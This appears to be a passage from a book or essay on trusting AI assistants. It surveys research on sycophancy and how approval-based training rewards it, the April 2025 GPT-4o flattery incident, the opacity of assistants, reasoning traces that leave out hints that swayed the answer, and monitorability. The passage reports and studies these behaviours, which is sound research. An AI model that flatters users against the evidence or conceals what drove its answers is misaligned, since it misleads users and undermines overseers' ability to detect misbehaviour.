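Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, so the 55% in the worked example is realistic. But much of this preference was for warranted agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer flattery. They add that a model could still learn to associate agreement in general with reward from data in which most of the agreement was warranted.

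Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when raters' preference for agreement carries over into the reward model. It depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one. A few comparisons in which raters firmly reject the agreeing reply can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply by 55% to 45% in nine comparisons out of ten, but reject it by 95% to 5% in the tenth. The average log-odds is then (9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10, or about −0.11, so gentle training would make the model agree less.

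Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which a simulated user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they scored 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then sampled several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sampling more replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Training on preferences therefore makes a model more sycophantic on some questions and less on others, so it is hard for a user to guess whether an endorsement reflects an assessment of the claim or a habit of agreeing.

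### What an endorsement is worth

An endorsement is evidence only to the extent that the adviser would have withheld it from a wrong idea. Imagine an adviser who endorses 95% of right ideas and 80% of wrong ones. If the user thinks her explanation has a 50% chance of being right, an endorsement should raise this to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

If the adviser endorsed only 20% of wrong ideas, the same endorsement should raise her confidence in an idea to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. The figures are invented, but they show that the user cannot judge the assistant by how often it agrees with her when she is right, since both advisers do so equally often.

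The more agreeable adviser's objections are still informative. He objects to 5% of right ideas and 20% of wrong ones, so an objection should lower her confidence in an idea from 50% to 20%. A user who finds an assistant agreeable should therefore pay more attention to its rare doubts than to its praise.

The danger grows when she treats repeated endorsements as separate pieces of evidence. Three independent endorsements from the stricter adviser would justify 99% confidence, while three from the agreeable one would justify only 63%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that an assistant can inflate a user's confidence just by choosing examples that fit her hypothesis. If she assumes the examples are representative, each one raises her confidence until she is nearly certain of whatever she first suggested. This can happen even if she has no bias of her own towards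 confirming evidence.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations with a user who starts undecided between a true and a false hypothesis. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, receives one piece of evidence from a chatbot and updates her belief by the rules of probability. Each piece is 1.5 times as likely under the hypothesis it supports as under the other, so she becomes 99% sure of the false one once she has received 12 more pieces for it than against it.

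An impartial chatbot almost never led simulated users to become sure of a false hypothesis. This happened significantly more often when even one reply in ten was sycophantic, meaning that the chatbot chose or invented evidence to suit the user's latest opinion. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became sure of the false hypothesis. Limiting the chatbot to selecting among true facts reduced these errors, as did warning users that it might be sycophantic, but neither measure eliminated them.

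These simulations show that careful reasoning does not fully protect users from being misled, but they do not measure how often real people are misled. Real users also talk to colleagues and read the news, while the simulated user relies only on the chatbot, but they may update their beliefs less carefully than she does.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of approval-based training going wrong in a product is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI soon published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, followed on 2 May by a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

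OpenAI trains its updates with several reward signals, based on criteria such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also said that user memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

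OpenAI gave no numbers, but an invented example shows how a modest change in weights could make an assistant flatter people more without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the primary signal scores the agreeable reply 0.3 lower than the correcting one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined gap is −0.14, and a model that starts with even odds of giving either reply and is trained with β = 0.1 agrees about 20% of the time. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the gap becomes +0.02 and the model agrees about 55% of the time.

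OpenAI ran its usual tests before the launch, and automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, users seemed to like the update. OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model, did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some worried more about a change in tone and style, and some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI required before deployment measured sycophancy. The company had to weigh the positive results against the testers' unease, and it launched the update.

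The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

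Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and reliability, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of testers' judgments even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for volunteers, better automated tests and clearer announcements of small updates, since it hadn't announced this one in advance. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose between several default personalities.

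These accounts come from OpenAI itself, and outsiders could not inspect the reward signals to confirm them. They are still unusually specific about a failed check. Some people at OpenAI sensed the problem before launch, but the company gave their observations less weight than evidence that users were pleased.

### What agreement does to trust

Experiments suggest that the A/B test gave a fair picture of what users like. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report two experiments on disputes between people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that sided either with them or with the community. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Half talked to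 a version instructed to treat their actions as justified.

Participants whose AI took their side felt more in the right, by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1.04 in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. Yet they rated the replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI's competence and integrity 6–9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

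However, the other half of the participants in the live experiment talked to an assistant that Cheng and colleagues had instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from people disliking the criticism or reconsidering because of it. The experiment compares approval with disapproval, so it can't show how much effect approval has compared with an even-handed reply.

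Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, which reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. Their neutral assistant offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The longest study had 1,364 participants. Some discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with an assigned assistant that was sycophantic, was neutral or challenged their views. The rest formed a control group without an assistant.

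Compared with the neutral group, users of the sycophantic assistant felt better understood and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. By the end they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family, a gap 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. They were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70) but spent no less time with other people. The assistant kept no memory between conversations, so stored information about the user cannot explain these effects.

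The sycophantic assistant did not make people significantly more certain of their views than the neutral one did. In an additional experiment with 1,099 participants, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. One might have expected otherwise from Cheng and colleagues' results. The two teams measured different things, but part of the earlier effect on people's judgments may have come from the disapproving assistant. The evidence for an effect on attachment looks stronger, because that effect appeared in comparison with a neutral assistant and lasted for weeks.

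In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried all three assistants without labels and picked one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Some people therefore want criticism and can recognise it, but a company that sets one default by majority choice would not give it to them.

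Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared people's trust in an assistant with its scores on standard tests. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They instructed an "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, a second to be mildly sycophantic, and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth received no instructions.

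| Version | Correct after repeated pressure to change its answer | Both sides of the same conflict told they were not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% |

Two hundred people then each talked with one of the four versions about policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They trusted the objective version less than the version without instructions (3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26) and found it the least respectful and least satisfying of the four. They trusted the strongly sycophantic version no more than the one without instructions. People may already get as much agreement as they want by default, in which case a company would gain little by adding more and might lose approval by reducing it.

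This doesn't show that participants preferred wrong answers, because they discussed questions of opinion and never saw the objective version stick to a correct answer under pressure. Naveed and Fain also note that their instructions changed the assistant's tone along with its readiness to agree, so a warmer way of disagreeing might have kept people's trust. In a separate study, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails they had written. The quality of their final drafts didn't differ detectably between versions of the assistant, which suggests that on easy tasks the main harm of sycophancy may be that people misjudge how good their work is.

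### Users who notice

Sycophancy can also lower trust when people recognise it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. Stock praise at the start of replies irritated many people. Others had compared ChatGPT's answer with another chatbot's, or noticed that it reversed its position when they reworded the question. Several said they lost trust as a result.

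Noshin and colleagues cite an experiment in which sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, apparently because the combination seemed insincere. Similarly, in the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy raised people's trust in the AI's integrity by less when the reply read like a message from a close friend than when it sounded more like a machine. A user may therefore discount gushing praise but accept the same endorsement in sober language.

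One person on the forum tested ChatGPT by proposing weak business ideas and found that it supported them all. This is a good test because it measures how often the assistant endorses bad ideas, which determines how much its endorsement is worth. The stricter adviser in the earlier example would endorse five wrong ideas in a row about once in 3,000 attempts, while the agreeable one would do so a third of the time. The ideas have to be wrong in subtle ways, or the test will show only whether the assistant can reject nonsense.

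People who notice sycophancy don't always rely on the assistant less. Some Reddit users who were isolated or dealing with trauma wanted affirmation and found it helpful. Chandra and colleagues cite published transcripts from two men who developed delusional beliefs while talking to chatbots. Both came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but continued anyway. The Reddit data can't show how common these reactions are, because the researchers searched for posts about sycophancy, and people who never noticed it had no reason to write one.

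### When the check is also the lesson

Customer ratings are a check on the quality of ordinary products, but they can also be used to train a chat assistant, as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were in April 2025. When users approve of an answer without noticing a mistake in it, the mistake goes uncorrected, and training on their approval makes the same kind of mistake more likely in future.

Suppose users send an assistant ideas that are wrong, and they give a correction a thumbs-up 60% of the time. They give an endorsement a thumbs-up 80% of the time if they miss the flaw and never if they spot it. If they spot one flaw in ten, endorsements get a thumbs-up 72% of the time, so training on the ratings favours endorsing wrong ideas over correcting them. Users would have to spot more than a quarter of the flaws for the ratings to favour correction. These numbers are also invented, and real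 users leave most replies unrated, but whenever people tend to like the errors they miss, those errors push the ratings towards endorsement.

The person who asked the question is often the least able to spot the flaw, because the mistaken belief is hers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training makes models more sycophantic when the people who write the requests also rate the replies. One result from Meta fits this conjecture, since the preference for agreement with invalid moral claims was strongest in Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet tested the conjecture directly.

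OpenAI's A/B tests are not an independent check on this process, because they draw on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A version trained to please users is likely to score well on them. The expert testers were more independent because they were judging the behaviour and had no personal stake in the advice. Users helped to expose the flattery in the April update, but only after the update had reached everyone, and the flattery was hard to miss. A smaller shift in the same direction might have brought no complaints.

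### Measuring and training against sycophancy

Developers can test for sycophancy without relying on user approval by giving a model questions with known answers, having a simulated user push for a wrong one and counting how often the model agrees. They can also penalise such agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. In their worked example, the penalty is 0.20, which exactly cancels the reward gap. Applying it requires reliably detecting when a model agrees with a user who is wrong, which is feasible for arithmetic but hard for a dispute between friends. The paper proves that the penalty works in theory but doesn't test it in training.

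Models seem to be improving on simple factual tests. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and that Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when challenged. In the 2026 tests by Naveed and Fain, even the strongly sycophantic version of GPT-5.4-mini switched to a wrong answer in only 9.7% of cases after a suggestion and 15.4% after a challenge. Because the models and scoring differ, the figures show the direction of change but not its size. The results for the objective version also show that instructions alone can make a current model much more resistant to this pressure, with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge (53.0% compared with 54.3%).

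But resisting one kind of sycophancy is weak evidence that a model will resist the others. The uninstructed version of GPT-5.4-mini often gave way under repeated pressure. When users said they really liked an argument, poem or mathematical solution, its feedback also became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons where the feedback differed. A developer who tested only whether the model changed its factual answers would miss this change in feedback.

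Replacing human raters with a model that scores replies against written criteria avoids some human biases, but the criteria can introduce their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a judge model write scoring criteria from values such as empathy and social harmony, then used its scores to train a small Llama model. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with criteria that emphasised these values than with criteria that suppressed them. This shows that well-meant criteria can reward agreement. It does not show that they usually do, because the researchers had searched for values likely to cause problems, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

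Personalisation, which OpenAI offered as part of its response in 2025, may also undermine these efforts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before her question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A model that shows little sycophancy when tested alone may show more when its context includes a user's profile, so developers need to test the whole product, including stored memories and chosen personalities.

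The user with the quarterly report can reduce the pressure on the assistant to agree by leaving her opinion out of the request. Among comparisons that showed a difference, GPT-5.4-mini gave warmer feedback in 79.5% when a user said she had written the work, but in only 45.6% when she said she had not. She could give the assistant the monthly sales and delivery dates and ask what might explain the fall, instead of asking whether her explanation is convincing. If it names the late delivery without being told her theory, its agreement is stronger evidence that she is right.

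## Opacity: what explanations and visible reasoning show

A system is opaque to people when they can't tell why it produced an output. Suppose the user gives the assistant her monthly figures without her theory, and it names the late delivery as the likely cause of the fall in sales. She would see the same sentence whether the assistant had compared the dates or had blamed the supplier because business reports often do.

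### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

Burrell (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity in *How the machine 'thinks'*. She wrote about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, but all three kinds also occur in chat assistants.

One kind of opacity is secrecy. The company usually hides the system prompt, so the user can't know whether an instruction in it affected her answer. The company may also change the model without telling her, as OpenAI did with the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering. It could end this kind of opacity by publishing the prompt and announcing changes to the model.

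Opacity can also come from the viewer's lack of expertise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model, links to a full system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks. Anyone can open it, but a finance manager who has never heard of reinforcement learning will get little from it. She needs training, or an expert she trusts to read it for her.

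The last kind of opacity remains even for an expert with full access. Anyone can download the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-R1, but a single weight means nothing by itself and may contribute to replies on thousands of unrelated subjects. An engineer could follow every multiplication that led to the words "late delivery" and still not know whether the model had compared the dates.

A law requiring companies to publish their models' weights would therefore give researchers more to study, but users still wouldn't know why they got a particular answer.

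### What users get instead

The user can ask the assistant to explain an answer. The explanation will be a reconstruction and may not describe what produced the answer, but it can still contain an argument that she can check. For example, if the assistant writes that sales fell in the week after the late delivery, she can look up the dates.

She can also ask the model how sure it is. If the answer were reliable, she would know which claims to check first, but models can misjudge themselves. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which four language models and a group of people predicted how well they would do at tasks such as trivia questions. Both the models and the people tended to overestimate how well they would do.

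Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is text produced before the answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, a trace can influence the answer. It might show that the model misread a column or assumed that the delivery affected every region.

How much of this text the user sees depends on the product. People can read DeepSeek-R1's trace in full. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries. A product can also hide the trace and display only a message that the assistant is thinking. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that general users have no established way to inspect the reasoning steps, because mainstream products often leave them out.

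### The calibration gap

An explanation that revealed nothing about how the system works could still help a user if it made right answers look more convincing than wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations do this, using GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now outdated.

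For each question, the researchers calculated the model's confidence in its answer from the probabilities it gave to tokens, which users normally don't see. They then showed people the answer with an explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Across the experiments, 301 participants each judged 40 answers, mostly on subjects in which they had no expertise.

Steyvers and colleagues measured two gaps between the model's confidence and people's. The calibration gap is the difference in how well each matches accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone who says "55%" about every answer from a model that is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but her estimates don't help identify which answers to reject.

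To measure discrimination, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people reading the default explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The default explanations therefore conveyed very little of the models' useful information about which answers were doubtful.

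People also overestimated how often the models answered multiple-choice questions correctly. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. This may explain some of the overestimate, because people who knew these models from easier questions had reason to expect better.

In further experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure" and more when it began "I am sure". They also trusted an answer more when its explanation was longer. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one 34. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of confidence, a difference that chance could explain.

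Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the two agreed. Both gaps narrowed, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one, though it would tell a user when to look elsewhere.

### Does visible reasoning help people catch errors?

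Reasoning traces are often far longer than the explanations in these experiments, and they contain steps that a reader can check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found that seeing these steps can help people evaluate a model's answers. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research in six formats, then planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited in university classes looked for the errors.

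With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants identified the flawed step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of sound solutions. With direct answers, the figures were 60.0% and 12.5%. More participants preferred a format in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out, but with it they found only 57.1% of errors and wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of sound solutions. A tidy layout can evidently make reasoning seem easier to check than it is.

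The percentages are rough because each participant judged only one solution per format in this task. The solutions were also short, averaging about four steps, and a direct answer gives a reader few steps to search. A real trace can run to thousands of tokens, and its errors may not be confined to one step.

Some errors are also much easier to notice than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people to judge a model's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable in a scene shown in a picture and described in words. Each person saw one piece of reasoning, which was either sound or contained a planted flaw. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of cases with a contradiction and 66.3% of cases with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of cases where the reasoning left out an important step or premise. They also reported an error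 in 15.5% of cases where the reasoning was sound, so some of the apparent detections were probably suspicion.

Confident wording made people less likely to detect errors but did not change how much they said they trusted the system. It multiplied the odds of reporting an error by about 0.61, which would lower a 50% chance to 38%. People who agreed with the model's verdict were also less likely to report a flaw in its reasoning. Moral questions have no agreed answers to check a verdict against, so these effects may be smaller for arithmetic.

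Palod and colleagues studied people who couldn't easily check the steps. They gave high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. They divided participants into five groups of 25, and each person judged eight answers. Besides the trace and its summary, the researchers tested an argument for the answer and paired arguments for and against it, all written by language models.

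| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures for the full trace don't support this, since people who saw it accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones. Seeing both sides seems to have helped people reject wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 of them, so the seven-point difference could easily be chance.

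Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they found it unhelpful. Their judgments were correct more often when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%). Finding a trace unhelpful may therefore be a better reason to doubt an answer than finding it helpful is to trust it.

People often know something that the assistant doesn't, such as that the supplier's delivery covered only one small product line. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether visible reasoning makes people neglect such knowledge in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. In their preregistered experiment, 752 participants predicted whether a fictional company had hired various candidates. For each candidate, participants made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation, and then predicted again. They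 earned money for each correct prediction.

For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality, the best predictor of the three. The AI didn't have this rating, and the researchers told participants so. Participants then agreed with the AI in 77.3% of cases if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% if they saw long reasoning. The extra rating improved their accuracy by 18.2, 16.2 and 15.0 percentage points respectively.

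The loss is small and may partly reflect a better start, since Chen and colleagues say that visible reasoning modestly improved accuracy while both sides had the same information. The increase in agreement is harder to dismiss, because participants knew exactly what the AI was missing. This increase hardly depended on the length of the reasoning, unlike confidence in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. This fits a claim in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence, so just having one can increase trust. The paper recommends making users answer a question, such as why a recommendation might be wrong, before they can accept the recommendation.

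### What traces leave out

In these experiments, people judged whether the reasoning was sound. A sound trace can still omit what led to the answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reports the factors that influenced the answer.

Without looking inside a model, researchers can test whether its reasoning trace shows what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say A. Then they ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

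Researchers at Anthropic applied this design to two models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a user who takes length as a sign of openness would tend to trust the less faithful traces.

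Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The hints acknowledged least often, at 35.5%, were those that pointed to an answer the model had supposedly given before. These rates depend on what counts as acknowledgment, and Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

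A user who sees only the final answer misses much more. In the companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched 10,506 cases in which a model had chosen the wrong answer suggested by a hint, looking for words related to that hint. They appeared in both the trace and the answer in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers.

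These figures are also approximate, because the search missed paraphrases and counted common words such as "source" and "pattern", which might appear in a trace for other reasons. Some models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. Still, the difference between traces and answers is too large for these problems to explain easily. Young examined full traces, so the results don't show how often summaries like those in commercial products would keep a mention of the hint.

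A model may leave a hint out of its reasoning without trying to hide it. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, so that no single step would be the place to mention it. Young suggests that training may be responsible, because a reward based only on the final answer does not encourage complete reasoning. Whatever the cause, omissions are hard for readers to notice. They were the flaw that participants in the study by Park and colleagues noticed least, and a missing hint leaves no gap in the argument.

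Traces are more informative when a model can't do the task without them. On a multiple-choice test, a model may settle on an answer before it writes anything. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) used a task on which capable models did no better than chance unless they wrote out the steps. The researchers replaced one step in a model's own reasoning with a wrong one and let it continue. Larger models were more likely to follow the altered step, which means their answers depended on the written text. A trace for a long calculation therefore deserves more weight than one for a quick judgment.

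Even an incomplete trace can help a supervisor. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that traces can reveal misbehaviour without reporting every influence on the output. But this benefit may not last. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra has lower monitorability than its previous model, meaning that people are less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that experts fear newer designs could eventually make reasoning steps completely opaque.

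### Does trust require reasons?

Findings like these support a general argument against trusting such systems. The argument is that trust in an answer is warranted only if people can access the reasons behind it, and chat assistants give no reasons that anyone can check, so trust in their answers is unwarranted.

Assistants can give reasons that users can check, if a reason means evidence that a claim is true. The view that they can't confuses this with another meaning of "reason", which is whatever caused the system to make the claim. Suppose a user thinks a late delivery caused a fall in sales, and the assistant points out that sales fell in March and the delivery was late in April. The user can check both dates and reject the theory without knowing what caused the assistant to mention them.

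The cause matters when she has to rely on the assistant's selection. Suppose she asks it to recommend a new supplier and it lists four real advantages of one company. If the assistant had a hidden instruction to favour that company, she could verify every advantage and still be misled, because it left out the rivals' advantages.

Another objection to the claim that trust requires access to reasons is that it would make much ordinary trust in experts and medicines unwarranted. Nobody can inspect an accountant's brain, and people often give sincere but wrong explanations of their own choices. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works.

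A defender of the argument can reply that we have other grounds for trust in these cases. An accountant has a track record and can lose her licence if she is careless. Her clients also share her psychology, so they can guess, for example, that she makes more mistakes when tired. Medicines go through trials that compare patients who take them with similar patients who don't.

This reply explains why an accountant deserves more trust than an unfamiliar chatbot, but anyone who makes it gives up the original claim by accepting that good evidence of reliability can warrant trust without access to reasons. The dispute is then about how much such evidence exists for an assistant.

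A user can learn how reliable a model is on tasks that she repeats and checks. Because the model's abilities are uneven, that record is a poor guide to other tasks, and she can't rely much on shared psychology, as she could with a person. The model has nothing to lose, so accountability falls on the company and on the user who signs the report. This accountability can still be useful if the company has to pay for errors, but the user may bear many of the costs.

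AI assistants can be tested in trials, but a medicine trial tests a fixed compound at a set dose for a particular illness. A company can change its assistant next month, and people can use it for anything they can type. The medical trials of GPT-4 described earlier came closer to the standard for medicines because they tested a particular system on set cases within a defined workflow. Their results justify some trust in that arrangement, but they are much weaker evidence about how well a newer assistant would serve a patient asking about a rash at home.

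Opacity is therefore a reason to withhold trust in some cases, but not all. Trust is unwarranted when a user can neither check the reasons given nor point to evidence that the system is reliable on that kind of task. Many people are in this position when they ask an assistant about an unfamiliar subject, which is also when they may most want its help.

### What testing and interpretability can supply

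Testing can show how often a system fails without explaining why. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 error-free trials, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The result applies only to requests like those in the test, and it assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

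Tests can also reveal some causes. The hint experiments changed one part of the input and found influences that the traces omitted. The user can test her supplier recommendation in a similar way by swapping the companies' names and keeping their details the same. If the assistant keeps recommending the same name across several attempts, the name is affecting its choice. But this works only for influences that someone thinks to vary, and a user can't remove a hidden system prompt.

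Interpretability researchers look for the causes of a model's output inside the model. They identify patterns in its internal activity that correspond to concepts or decisions, then change those patterns and observe the effect, as in the earlier experiment that inserted the concept of bread. This work can reveal that a reasoning trace is misleading. Young cites a study by Boppana and colleagues that used probes, small programs trained to read a model's internal activity, and found that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it.

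So far these methods recover only parts of a model's computation, so they don't fully explain why it gave a particular answer. A probe finds only what researchers trained it to detect, so a negative result isn't good evidence that there was no hidden influence. The methods also require access to the model's internals, which companies with private weights can refuse to outsiders. Even if a company ran a probe on every reply, the user with the quarterly report would see only the result, and she would need evidence that the probe was reliable.

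## Scale: one model in everyone's conversations

In AI research, "scale" usually means the number of weights in a model and the amount of text and computation used to train it. The scale of deployment is the number of conversations that use the same weights. A model's size doesn't determine this number, since a company could put a small model on every phone. The scale of deployment matters to users because they all encounter the same model's mistakes and habits, and they all lose the model when the company replaces it.

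Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. Those users are spread across several models, but one model can still advise far more people than any human could.

Suppose the user with the quarterly report asks whether a sale that her company invoiced in March but delivered in April belongs in the first quarter. The assistant says it does. She calls a friend at another firm for a second opinion, and he asks his own assistant, which gives the same answer. If both assistants run on the same model, the second answer should reassure her less than an independent opinion would.

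### A thousand accountants or one model

Suppose 1,000 finance managers each ask a different accountant this question. Each accountant has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. On average 10 managers get a wrong answer, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. The number of wrong answers will almost always be between 1 and 20.

Now imagine they all ask the same model, and there is a 1% chance that it learned a wrong rule about this type of sale in training. The average is still 10 wrong answers, but the standard deviation is about 100, because there is a 99% chance that no manager gets a wrong answer and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

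When managers rely on different accountants, one accountant's wrong answer is fairly easy to discover, because a manager who compares notes with others will find that nearly all of them heard something different. If they all use the same model and it is wrong, they are likely to have the same wrong answer, so comparing notes only makes them more confident. But once someone outside the group notices the error, the model's developer may be able to fix it for everyone with one update, whereas each mistaken accountant has to be corrected separately. Shared errors are therefore most dangerous where nobody outside the group of users is checking, or where the damage is much worse if it happens everywhere at once.

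Most real advisers fall between these extremes. If the errors of n advisers have an average correlation of ρ, their combined opinion is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. With ρ = 0 this is n, and with ρ = 1 it is 1. As *Odds Law* (2026) points out, even a correlation of 0.1 reduces a committee of 1,000 to the equivalent of about ten independent voters. Adding members can never raise the total above 1/ρ.

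### Asking another copy

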